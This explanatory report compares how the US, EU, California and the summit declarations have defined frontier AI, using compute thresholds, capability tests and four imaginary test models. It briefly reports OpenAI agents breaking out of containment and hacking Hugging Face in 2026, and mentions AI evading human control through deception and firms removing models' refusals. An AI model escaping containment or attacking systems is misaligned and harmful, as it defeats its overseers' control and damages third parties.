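# How governments have defined frontier AI, and why the boundaries shift

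## What a legal definition of frontier AI has to do

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, governments in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have written special rules for these models. They worry that a very capable model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or that it could act outside its developer's control. Any such rule has to define which models it covers. Governments have set that boundary in different ways and have changed it more than once.

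One difficulty is that the frontier keeps moving. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven frontier models in mid-May 2026, including ChatGPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. Four weeks later the US government barred non-citizens from using two models that were not on that list, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

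### Models, training and operations

A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data, such as a large share of the text on the internet, and that people can adapt to many tasks, including answering questions, translating, writing software and operating other programs. Familiar chatbots run on foundation models. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine step by step how an input turns into an output.

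Training sets a model's weights, which start out random. The training program takes a passage of text, uses the current weights to predict the next word, compares the prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. After this main run, most developers do post-training, in which they train the model on selected examples or let it attempt tasks and reinforce whatever earned a high score (reinforcement learning).

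A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication on a chip. Sexton compares computing to an abacus, where the amount of computing is roughly the number of times the beads move. Laws use training compute, the total number of operations in a training run. People often confuse this total with chip speed, which is measured in operations per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second (a million billion) would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand such chips would need less than twelve days for the same training compute, if they could all run at full speed.

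Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. More operations let a developer train a model with more weights, which can capture more patterns, or train it on more data, which supplies more examples of those patterns, or both. Researchers have found that prediction errors fall fairly regularly as model size, data and compute grow together, and that a model that predicts better usually also does better at tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. No theory guarantees this pattern, and it has exceptions that matter a great deal to lawmakers. Better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs and gives it much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute.

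### What the definition switches on

A legal definition of frontier AI determines which developers have special duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS looked at nine frameworks, some of them voluntary, and found that all nine call on developers to write a safety protocol, publish it, assess the model's risks, and take measures against those risks. Under California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen, a developer normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, and 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. A company needs to know whether the definition covers it to know whether these deadlines apply.

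The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, describes the problems a vague definition causes in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Cautious companies do more than the law requires, others do too little by mistake and are punished for it, and the public pays for extra enforcement and for lawsuits about who is covered. A usable definition therefore has to be clear in advance, cheap to check and hard to evade.

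Developers need to know in advance whether a model will be covered because some duties begin before the model exists. The first US order on the subject, issued in 2023, applied even to companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model. A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before starting it, since it knows roughly which chips it will use and for how long, but it can generally measure the model's capabilities only after training. This difference explains much of the appeal of compute as a legal criterion.

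California wrote these criteria into its statute. The state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions, and its page on that review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, lists what it must consider. Developers should be able to find out early, if possible before training, whether the law covers them. This should be simple to work out, and people other than the developer should be able to verify the answer.

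A federal scheme lacks that last property. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability to decide which ones are covered. Officials finalized the accompanying framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. A developer can ask the government whether its own model is covered, but nobody else can work out the answer. Since participation is voluntary, this does less harm than it would in a law with fines.

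Companies can try to avoid any measurable criterion by adjusting what it measures. If a law covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations but counted only the main training run, a developer could stop that run at 9×10^25 and do the rest of the work in post-training. California's definition prevents this by including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes in the total. A company could also stay under a revenue limit by putting its models in a small subsidiary, so California counts the revenue of affiliates too.

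Lawmakers mostly care about risk, but risk is harder to predict and verify than the other criteria a definition could use. *Legal Considerations* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. The closer a criterion is to risk, the more relevant but less precise the definition becomes.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A legal definition of frontier AI can be over-inclusive, covering models that do not pose the risk the rule is meant to reduce, or under-inclusive, leaving out models that do. The Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 commentary *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* calls over-inclusion a compliance tax on developers whose models are nowhere near catastrophic, and says it blurs a category that was supposed to be exceptional.

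With a single number, lawmakers can only trade one error for the other, because a higher threshold lets more dangerous models through and a lower one covers more harmless ones. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford a run of any given size. Sexton cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that 239 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, up from a handful in early 2026. Better methods also let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. A fixed number can therefore become more over-inclusive and more under-inclusive at the same time.

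Lawmakers can widen the category by adding a second criterion with "or", or narrow it by adding one with "and". California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used each approach in a different version. A draft from May of that year covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or models that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The final text covered models above 10^26 operations only if the training had also cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations* interprets the draft as an attempt to avoid missing small but capable models, and the final text as an attempt to avoid including cheap ones. Lawmakers can also use the threshold as a presumption. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that crosses it is presumed to belong in the category, but the developer may argue against this.

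The same two errors can occur in a law's other definitions. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The problem was the law's definition of a reportable incident, not its definition of a frontier model. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks the governor should have signed SB 1047.

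### Five ways of drawing the line

A comparison with the best models covers any model at least as capable as the strongest models of the day. A compute threshold covers any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. A capability test depends on a measurement of what the model can do, such as how many flaws it finds in a standard set of programs. A developer-size test depends on the company, usually its annual revenue, instead of the model. A use list covers any AI system, however small, that someone uses for a listed application, such as sorting job applicants or scoring borrowers.

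The criteria differ in when a developer can know whether it meets them. A developer knows its previous year's revenue before training starts, and can estimate compute at about the same time. It can't test capabilities until it has a trained model. Comparing that model with other companies' models requires knowledge of those models, some of which have not been released. If a definition lists uses, coverage depends on what customers do with the system, which the developer may never learn.

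Governments often combine these criteria, but a rule can also apply without separating frontier models from others. In November 2026, a review for the state of California recommended baseline safety standards for all AI developers, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Such standards would remove the need to decide whether a model is at the frontier, but they would also cover many harmless models.

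### Four test models

It is easier to compare definitions by putting the same cases through each of them. The four models below are imaginary.

Model A is a general agent, meaning it carries out long tasks by itself using software tools. It is among the best in the world at finding software flaws. Its developer has $10 billion in annual revenue and used 6×10^25 operations to train it, which falls between the two training thresholds that appear most often in law, 10^25 and 10^26.

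A firm of 40 people trained Model B by distillation on the outputs of another company's model. Training Model B took 4×10^24 operations, about one seventy-fifth of the 3×10^26 used to train the larger model, and Model B is nearly as capable.

Model C only forecasts the weather, for a national weather service. Its training took 2×10^26 operations. This figure is deliberately too large to be plausible for a weather model, so that the largest of the four models by compute is also arguably the least dangerous.

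Model D learned from biological sequences, the strings of letters that represent DNA and proteins. Its training took 3×10^23 operations, one two-hundredth of Model A's. It cannot hold a conversation. The worry is that models like it could help someone design a pathogen.

It seems a rule meant to catch models that could do grave harm should cover A and B but not C. D is harder to classify because the answer depends on what it can do with the sequences it has learned, and its size is a poor guide to that.

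### The main definitions, 2023 to December 2026

*Legal Considerations* gives the wording of the US, Californian and European texts up to 2024, and the Center for Data Innovation and CSIS set the later ones side by side. Leaving export controls aside, the main definitions are these:

| Date | Instrument | Kind of criterion | Number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Capability description, with a compute threshold as placeholder | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |
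| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Comparison with the best models | None | Political declaration, not binding |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Comparison with the best models | None | Voluntary company pledge |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Comparison with the best models; compute threshold as a presumption; designation by the Commission | 10^25 operations | In force |
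| June 2024 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use list | None | Law; duties start in stages |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Compute threshold and training cost | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Vetoed |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Compute threshold; developer size for the strictest duties | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025, amended March 2026 | New York RAISE Act | Compute threshold and developer size | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue | Enacted |
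| 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Compute threshold and developer size | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue | Enacted |
| June 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 | Capability test (hacking ability) | Classified | In force; voluntary for developers |
| 2026 | Great American AI Act, US House draft | Compute threshold and developer size | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue | Discussion draft |
| November 2026 | California review of AI safety law | None: baseline standards for all AI developers | None | Recommendation |

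## Frontier as a comparison with the best models: the summit declarations

The word "frontier" moved from research into policy in 2023. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that governments should set safety standards for a narrow class of models. It defined "frontier models" as very capable foundation models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to create "severe risks to public safety", such as helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon or evading human control through deception. This definition does not depend on how a model ranks against others, so any number of models could qualify, including none.

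"Frontier AI Regulation," a 2023 paper, called for duties to begin before anyone knew what a model could do. According to the paper, no model released by mid-2023 had dangerous capabilities, but the next generation might, and there was no known reliable way to predict them. As a practical substitute, it suggested that one way to find the models that could be dangerous was to look for those that advance the state of the art. The paper acknowledged that its definition was too imprecise for a law.

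Later that month the White House announced voluntary pledges by seven companies, which kept only the comparison with existing models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited promises about particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It listed that frontier as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), concluded that the pledges would apply only to the next generation of models. The models in use that summer were exempt, as was any new model that only matched GPT-4, because the wording required a model to be more powerful than its predecessors.

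In September a second group of companies signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which now covered models more powerful than the signing company's own "current most advanced model". The change suited companies well behind GPT-4, which might never have released a model covered by the July wording. The new threshold was also far easier to apply, since a company can compare its own models in private. But it differed between companies, and even a mediocre model was covered if it was more powerful than the company's previous best.

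The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its discussion paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (UK government, 2023), defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed" what "today's most advanced models" can do. At the time, according to the paper, this mostly meant large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union then adopted the same comparison in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), and added "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The wording leaves open whether a narrow system must also match the most advanced models. It's hard to see how a protein model could match a chatbot, but no one has had to settle the question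 because the declaration isn't binding.

The next version of the definition is in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, which sixteen companies signed in May 2024 (AGORA, 2024). It drops narrow AI, adds "systems" next to "models", and replaces "today's most advanced models" with "the most advanced models". All the promises in the document apply only to frontier AI, so the definition sets the scope of the whole pledge.

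| Date | Text | Kind of model | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | Highly capable foundation models | None: the model could be dangerous |
| July 2023 | White House, first group of companies | Generative models | More powerful than "the current industry frontier" |
| September 2023 | White House, second group | Generative models | More powerful than the company's own best model |
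| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | General-purpose models and some narrow AI | Match or exceed "today's most advanced models" |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | General-purpose models or systems | Match or exceed "the most advanced models" |

### Does the yardstick move?

"Today" in a dated document can mean the day it was signed or the day someone applies it. On the first reading, the Bletchley Declaration permanently compares models with GPT-4 and its rivals of November 2023. Every later model that equals them is frontier AI, so the category grows each year. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports a count by Epoch AI that gives some idea of the speed. GPT-4 was the first model at its scale of training compute, in March 2023, and by June 2025 there were 33 such models from 12 developers. Training compute is only a rough guide to capability, but a standard fixed in 2023 would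 clearly have stopped picking out a small group within two years.

On the second reading, the comparison is always with the best models at the time, so the category stays small and older models drop out as new ones arrive.

The White House clause of July 2023 comes closest to a fixed standard because it names specific models. The Seoul wording better fits a standard that moves as models improve, since "the most advanced models" has no date attached and the signatories were making promises about models they had not yet built. But nothing in the Seoul text rules out a fixed standard, which could also apply to future models. Wording such as "at the time of release" would have removed the ambiguity.

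*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed number for model size or training compute, and the boundary changes with technical progress. The boundary also depends on the tools and permissions a model has. Under this definition, a model could become frontier AI without further training if someone connected it to a laboratory robot or gave it the passwords to a server.

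### What the later declarations call these systems

The Seoul Declaration, which governments agreed at the same summit, refers to organisations developing "frontier AI" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). It also cites the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, which uses a different term, "Advanced AI Systems", in its title. "Advanced" also implies a comparison, though a looser one.

Governments left Seoul intending to develop proposals on severe risks from frontier models in time for the next summit in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. France then renamed the event the AI Action Summit, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* by the defence think tank RUSI. In February 2025, 58 countries signed a statement there calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, The Brussels Times reported in *Paris Summit* (2025).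 Those adjectives describe the AI that the signatories want, without identifying a class of models that worries them. The United States and Britain did not sign. Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, found nothing concrete in the statement about AI risks and quoted the physicist Max Tegmark's complaint that it ignored the consensus reached at Bletchley.

A year later, in New Delhi, 87 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026). The declaration is about "AI systems" in general and does not use the word "frontier". Its passage on security relies on voluntary, industry-led measures.

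"Frontier" did survive in New Delhi, in the title of a separate company pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories, listed in The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. They promised to improve how they measure the use of AI in the economy and how they test models across languages and cultures. For these purposes, a modest model that many people use matters as much as the best one, so the pledge did not need to separate frontier models from others. Here "frontier" is a compliment to the companies and has no connection with severe risk. Singh, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, describe the summits as moving from the existential risks of frontier AI to the real-world impact of AI.

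The number of endorsing countries rose from 28 to 58 to 87 as the subject broadened. One likely reason is that all countries use AI but few have a company that trains frontier models. For most governments, a declaration about frontier models concerns an industry based in other countries.

The word "frontier" returned in November 2026 in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The *Paris Call* uses "frontier models" throughout without defining the term, but it cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork, so a reader could apply the Seoul definition. It also calls for evaluation tools that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", which fits a definition that shifts as the best models improve.

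Some of the promises apply specifically to "developers of frontier models", who will disclose known risks and build mechanisms for shutting a model down, even during training. The companies listed in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a copy of the same text, include OpenAI and Anthropic. The list also includes Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters. Under the Seoul definition, an image generator is probably not a frontier model, since it doesn't perform a wide variety of tasks. It is therefore unclear whether these promises apply to either firm.

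Even the list of signatories differs between published versions. Canada's first announcement had six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch page has nine of each. Canada's announcement left the list open to new signatories, Anadolu Ajansı (2026) reported in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

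### The argument that a relative definition never goes out of date

A number written into a law in 2023 may look silly by 2027. "The most advanced models" seems immune to this, because the phrase always refers to something current. The argument has three premises:

1. The yardstick moves with the technology.
2. People can tell which models match the yardstick.
3. The models at the top are the ones that need special rules.

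If all three hold, governments never have to amend the definition.

Whether Premise 1 is true depends on how the text is drafted. It holds for the Seoul text on its more natural reading, but fails for a text that lists 2023 models. Drafters can easily fix this.

Premise 2 is harder to defend because a model has many capabilities, and the Seoul text does not specify which of them count. Suppose one model is the best in the world at finding software flaws and tenth best at everything else. It is frontier AI if matching the leaders in one respect is enough, as are dozens of other models, but not if it has to match them in every respect. The White House clauses used the word "overall", which implies a single score, but named no way to calculate one. Lists of frontier models therefore tend to rest on judgement. Sexton's list of seven, for instance, includes Mistral Large 3 alongside Claude Opus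 4.7, with no measurement that would place Mistral Large 3 there.

The comparison is harder to make before a model is trained. Anderljung and colleagues considered a rule based on comparison with earlier models, but noted that a planned model may have more compute and data than another and still turn out weaker because the other has a better algorithm. A regulator would have to know which differences matter, and that information is often a trade secret.

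The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a more usable definition. According to Rijo, it counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can test all the older models used for comparison, since these have been in public use for at least a year. The choice of benchmarks is still open, but people could agree on them.

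I think Premise 3 fails for any purely relative wording, because a model's danger does not depend on its rank. A model released in January might be the best in the world and able to walk a novice through making a pathogen. If a rival releases a better one in April, and the Seoul wording is read as a comparison with the best models at the time, the January model is no longer frontier AI, even though its capabilities have not changed. A company might answer that it promised to assess its frontier models "across the AI lifecycle", so a model that has been frontier AI keeps that status. That reading is reasonable, but it is not stated in the text, and it would not cover a new model released in May that is equal to the January one.

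The same reasoning applies to a model just below the top. If the best model is dangerous, one that scores two points lower is probably dangerous too, but it does not "match or exceed" the best. An earlier definition, which Anderljung and colleagues quote in a footnote, included models "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models", provided they also differed from other models in scale, design or mix of capabilities.

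The Forum's twelve-month delay reduces both problems. The January model stays in the category until its rival has been in wide use for a year, so it is covered for about fifteen months instead of three. A slightly weaker model released in May is also covered if it outperforms everything that was already in wide use the previous May. Old models still leave the category once the delay ends, even if they are dangerous.

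Anderljung and colleagues discussed a version of the comparison that avoids this problem. It would cover any model that could outperform the models that tests have shown to be safe. The bar would rise when somebody showed that a stronger model was safe, but not when a stronger model was merely released, so the January model would stay covered no matter how many rivals overtook it. But showing that a model is safe is much harder than ranking it, and Anderljung and colleagues thought the downsides were significant.

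A relative definition can also cover too many models. Anderljung and colleagues judged that the best models of mid-2023 did not appear to have the capabilities they feared, but a rule for "the most advanced models" would have covered them. As models improve, such a rule may instead miss a growing number of dangerous models that are not among the most advanced. A relative definition stays current about which models are ahead, but not necessarily about which ones need rules.

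### Why vagueness costs less in a pledge

The Seoul commitments can use a definition like this, which would work poorly in a criminal statute, because they carry no fines and apply only to the companies that signed them. Each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk and publishes them in a safety framework. The comparison with the best models determines only which models a company assesses, and the thresholds determine what it does about them. If the definition covers a harmless model by mistake, the company assesses it, finds little risk and carries on.

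The duties in these pledges are loose, and a sharper definition of the covered models would not have changed that. GovAI, a research centre, noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the July 2023 commitments do not explain how test results should affect the decision to release a model.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. Ten of them were among the sixteen original Seoul signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, were not on the list, although the deadline for publishing a policy had passed in February. Any of the six could argue that it kept its promise because none of its models matches the most advanced ones, so it had nothing to assess. Outsiders have no agreed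 way to check that claim. Even without fines, a pledge works only if people can tell when a company has failed to keep it, and this definition makes that difficult.

A vague definition is a much bigger problem when a law imposes penalties. The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" in almost the same words as the summit declarations, but it also presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds a set threshold.

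### The four test models under the Seoul wording

Model A, the general agent that is among the best at finding software flaws, is very likely frontier AI under the summit declarations, because it does many kinds of task and matches the leading models in at least one important respect. Its training compute and its developer's revenue are irrelevant. A stricter but less likely reading would require it to match the leading models in every respect.

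Model B, the distilled copy, is nearly as capable as the larger model it learned from. If the larger model is the best in the world, Model B is not frontier AI on a strict reading. It probably is under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, because a close copy of a new model should outperform anything that has been in wide use for a year. The classification has little practical effect, because a firm of 40 people is unlikely to have signed any commitments.

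Model C only forecasts the weather, so it isn't general-purpose and correctly falls outside the definition, regardless of the size of its training run.

Model D, trained on DNA and protein sequences, also falls outside the Seoul wording, and its exclusion is more worrying. The Bletchley clause on harmful narrow AI might have included it, but the companies at Seoul left that clause out. Anderljung and colleagues offer a defence of the exclusion: they deliberately left out narrow models, even dangerous ones, because they thought more targeted regulation suited them better. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* instead includes the most capable models in specialized domains. That definition would cover Model D. It might also cover Model C, the weather forecaster, unless the report's reference to major risks excludes it.

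## General-purpose AI and systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns the comparison in the summit declarations into binding law. A company that breaks its rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Act's general-purpose AI (GPAI) category covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A narrower category within it, GPAI models with systemic risk, is the EU's counterpart to frontier AI. As Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) explain in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, the rules also apply to American companies that want to operate in the EU market.

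### How general models got into the Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose. It classed software that ranked job applicants as high-risk, because it listed recruitment as a sensitive use, but did not class spam filters that way. This works for a system built for one task. A model that can write poems, summarise contracts and rank job applicants has no single purpose, so its developer could truthfully say it had not built a recruitment tool. The proposal placed the duties on whoever turned the model into a recruitment tool, often a customer who had never seen the training data.

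The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its own text in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It added a category called "general purpose AI system" for systems that their providers intended to perform generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition, translation or answering questions. If such a system might be put to a high-risk use, some of the high-risk requirements would apply to it once the Commission had specified how. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. The Council's text therefore covered general systems but still based their risk on how they might be used.

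The European Parliament's June 2023 text regulated models themselves, which it called "foundation models". In a history of several legal definitions of AI for Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues describe Parliament's plan as a series of public disclosures for all foundation models, whatever their risk category. The plan had no upper tier, so providers of less capable models would have had the same duties as the provider of GPT-4.

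According to Lenhart and colleagues, the Council preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct in the final negotiations, because it feared that rules would hold back emerging European firms. France, Germany and Italy pushed hardest for this. The Commission proposed tiers, with heavier duties for models with "high impact capabilities". The deal of December 2023 adopted the tiers and made codes of practice a way to comply. It also introduced a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the one in the US executive order issued six weeks earlier.

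The original difficulty remains. Lenhart and colleagues cite an example from Boine and Rolnick (2025) in which a teacher uses a chatbot to evaluate pupils. Education is on the high-risk list, and it is unclear whether using the chatbot this way makes the teacher or the school the provider of a high-risk system.

### The wording of Article 3

Article 3 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains three definitions that build on one another.

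Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems or applications. The definition applies whether the developer sells access to the model or lets people download it. It excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before their developers put them on the market, an exception that has become important in 2026.

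Under Article 3(64), a GPAI model has high-impact capabilities if it can do at least as much as has been "recorded in the most advanced" GPAI models. This is the Seoul comparison with the word "recorded" added, which suggests that the capabilities have been measured. The definition gives no date, so it is again unclear whether the standard changes as new models are released.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the models.

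Lenhart and colleagues object to the word "specific". Discrimination and manipulative design have long been common in ordinary software, so it is unclear whether they count as systemic risks when a general model causes them. The word is also a problem for more extreme dangers. If the best model of 2025 could help a novice make a pathogen, and dozens of mediocre models could do so by 2027, the danger would have grown, but a lawyer could argue that it was no longer specific to the most advanced models.

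### The 2025 guidelines

Developers cannot measure "significant generality", so in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how it would apply the definition. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they indicate what the Commission will enforce.

A model is probably a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission calls this an "indicative criterion" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model above the compute threshold does not count if it is good at only a narrow set of tasks, and a smaller model counts if it turns out to be general.

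The Commission's guidelines set the compute threshold at 10^23 operations because developers typically use about that many to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. The guidelines also consider whether a model can generate language, because language lets it communicate, store knowledge and reason, which no other kind of output allows to the same degree. The Commission's examples of models outside the general-purpose category include ones that transcribe speech, sharpen images or generate music, even if their training took more than 10^23 operations.

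This threshold is low, since a hundred chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would reach 10^23 in under twelve days. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, shows that the working paper published for consultation earlier that year had proposed an even lower figure of 10^22. Lenhart and colleagues point out that the guidelines never explain "competently". It is therefore unclear whether a model that performs fifty tasks badly is general-purpose.

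Many companies take someone else's model and train it further. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider itself, with its own duties, if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3×10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24.

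Those who modify a model often don't know how much compute was used to train the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fallback thresholds for this case. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, about 3.3×10^24, if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other GPAI model. Oddly, if Model A took 6×10^25 operations to train, a modifier who knows that figure becomes a provider above 2×10^25 operations, while one who doesn't becomes a provider at a sixth of that.

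Very few modifications in 2024 would have come near one third of the original model's training compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of the compute of the main training run, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Some modifications are dangerous even though they use very little compute. For example, a firm can remove a model's trained refusals, which may raise the risk far more than a large training run that improves the model's Portuguese. The general test of a significant change in systemic risk might still cover that firm, but the one-third threshold alone would not.

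All GPAI providers must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, unless their models are classed as posing systemic risk.

### Entering the upper tier

A provider in the upper tier must also evaluate its model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a GPAI model enters the tier if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by appropriate tools, indicators and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51(2), a GPAI model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25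 operations, a total that includes some computation besides the main training run.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. The two weeks will usually start when the provider learns this, because providers plan large training runs in advance. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each running at 10^15 operations per second, would pass 10^25 operations in about 28 hours.

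With its notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the provider fails to substantiate this argument, the Commission must reject it and the model stays in the systemic-risk tier. Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

The notification duty depends on a model's capability, and training compute only creates a presumption about it. A developer that trains a model with 5×10^24 operations therefore also has to notify if the model matches the best in the world. But the developer would first have to reach that conclusion about its own model, and it has a strong incentive not to.

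For models that nobody reports, the Commission can use designation. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters (weights)
- the quality or size of the training data
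- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

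The listed criteria have no weights or passing score. In answers to questions about AI agents, the European Commission has written that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The criterion of reach departs furthest from the summit declarations, because a widely used model could qualify without being the most capable at anything. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) studied this criterion for the Commission's research centre in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*.

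A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of the models in the tier, while protecting trade secrets.

### Why 10^25 is a presumption

The Act defines general-purpose models with systemic risk by comparing them with the most advanced models, and it treats the 10^25 compute threshold as evidence that a model meets that definition. Summaries of the Act often treat the number itself as the definition, and even the European Commission's *General FAQ* labels the capability route the "compute threshold condition".

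The European Commission's *Recital 111* page gives the lawmakers' reasons for the compute threshold. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law.) People may only understand the full range of a model's capabilities after its release, when customers start using it. Compute was a relevant approximation of capability given the state of the art when the Act entered into force, so the threshold lets the duties begin before anyone can apply the definition.

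Because the 10^25 threshold is only a presumption, the Act also allows classification errors to be corrected. A developer whose huge training run produced a poor model can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate an excellent model that was trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold. The presumption also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the test results. A regulator that had to prove high capability from outside would be slow and would probably lose some cases it should win.

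Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve as an initial filter to identify models for closer scrutiny, and generally should not determine by itself which safeguards a developer needs. They judge the EU's approach largely consistent with this, since the main duties above 10^25 FLOP are to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and assess its risks, and the risk assessment then determines the safeguards.

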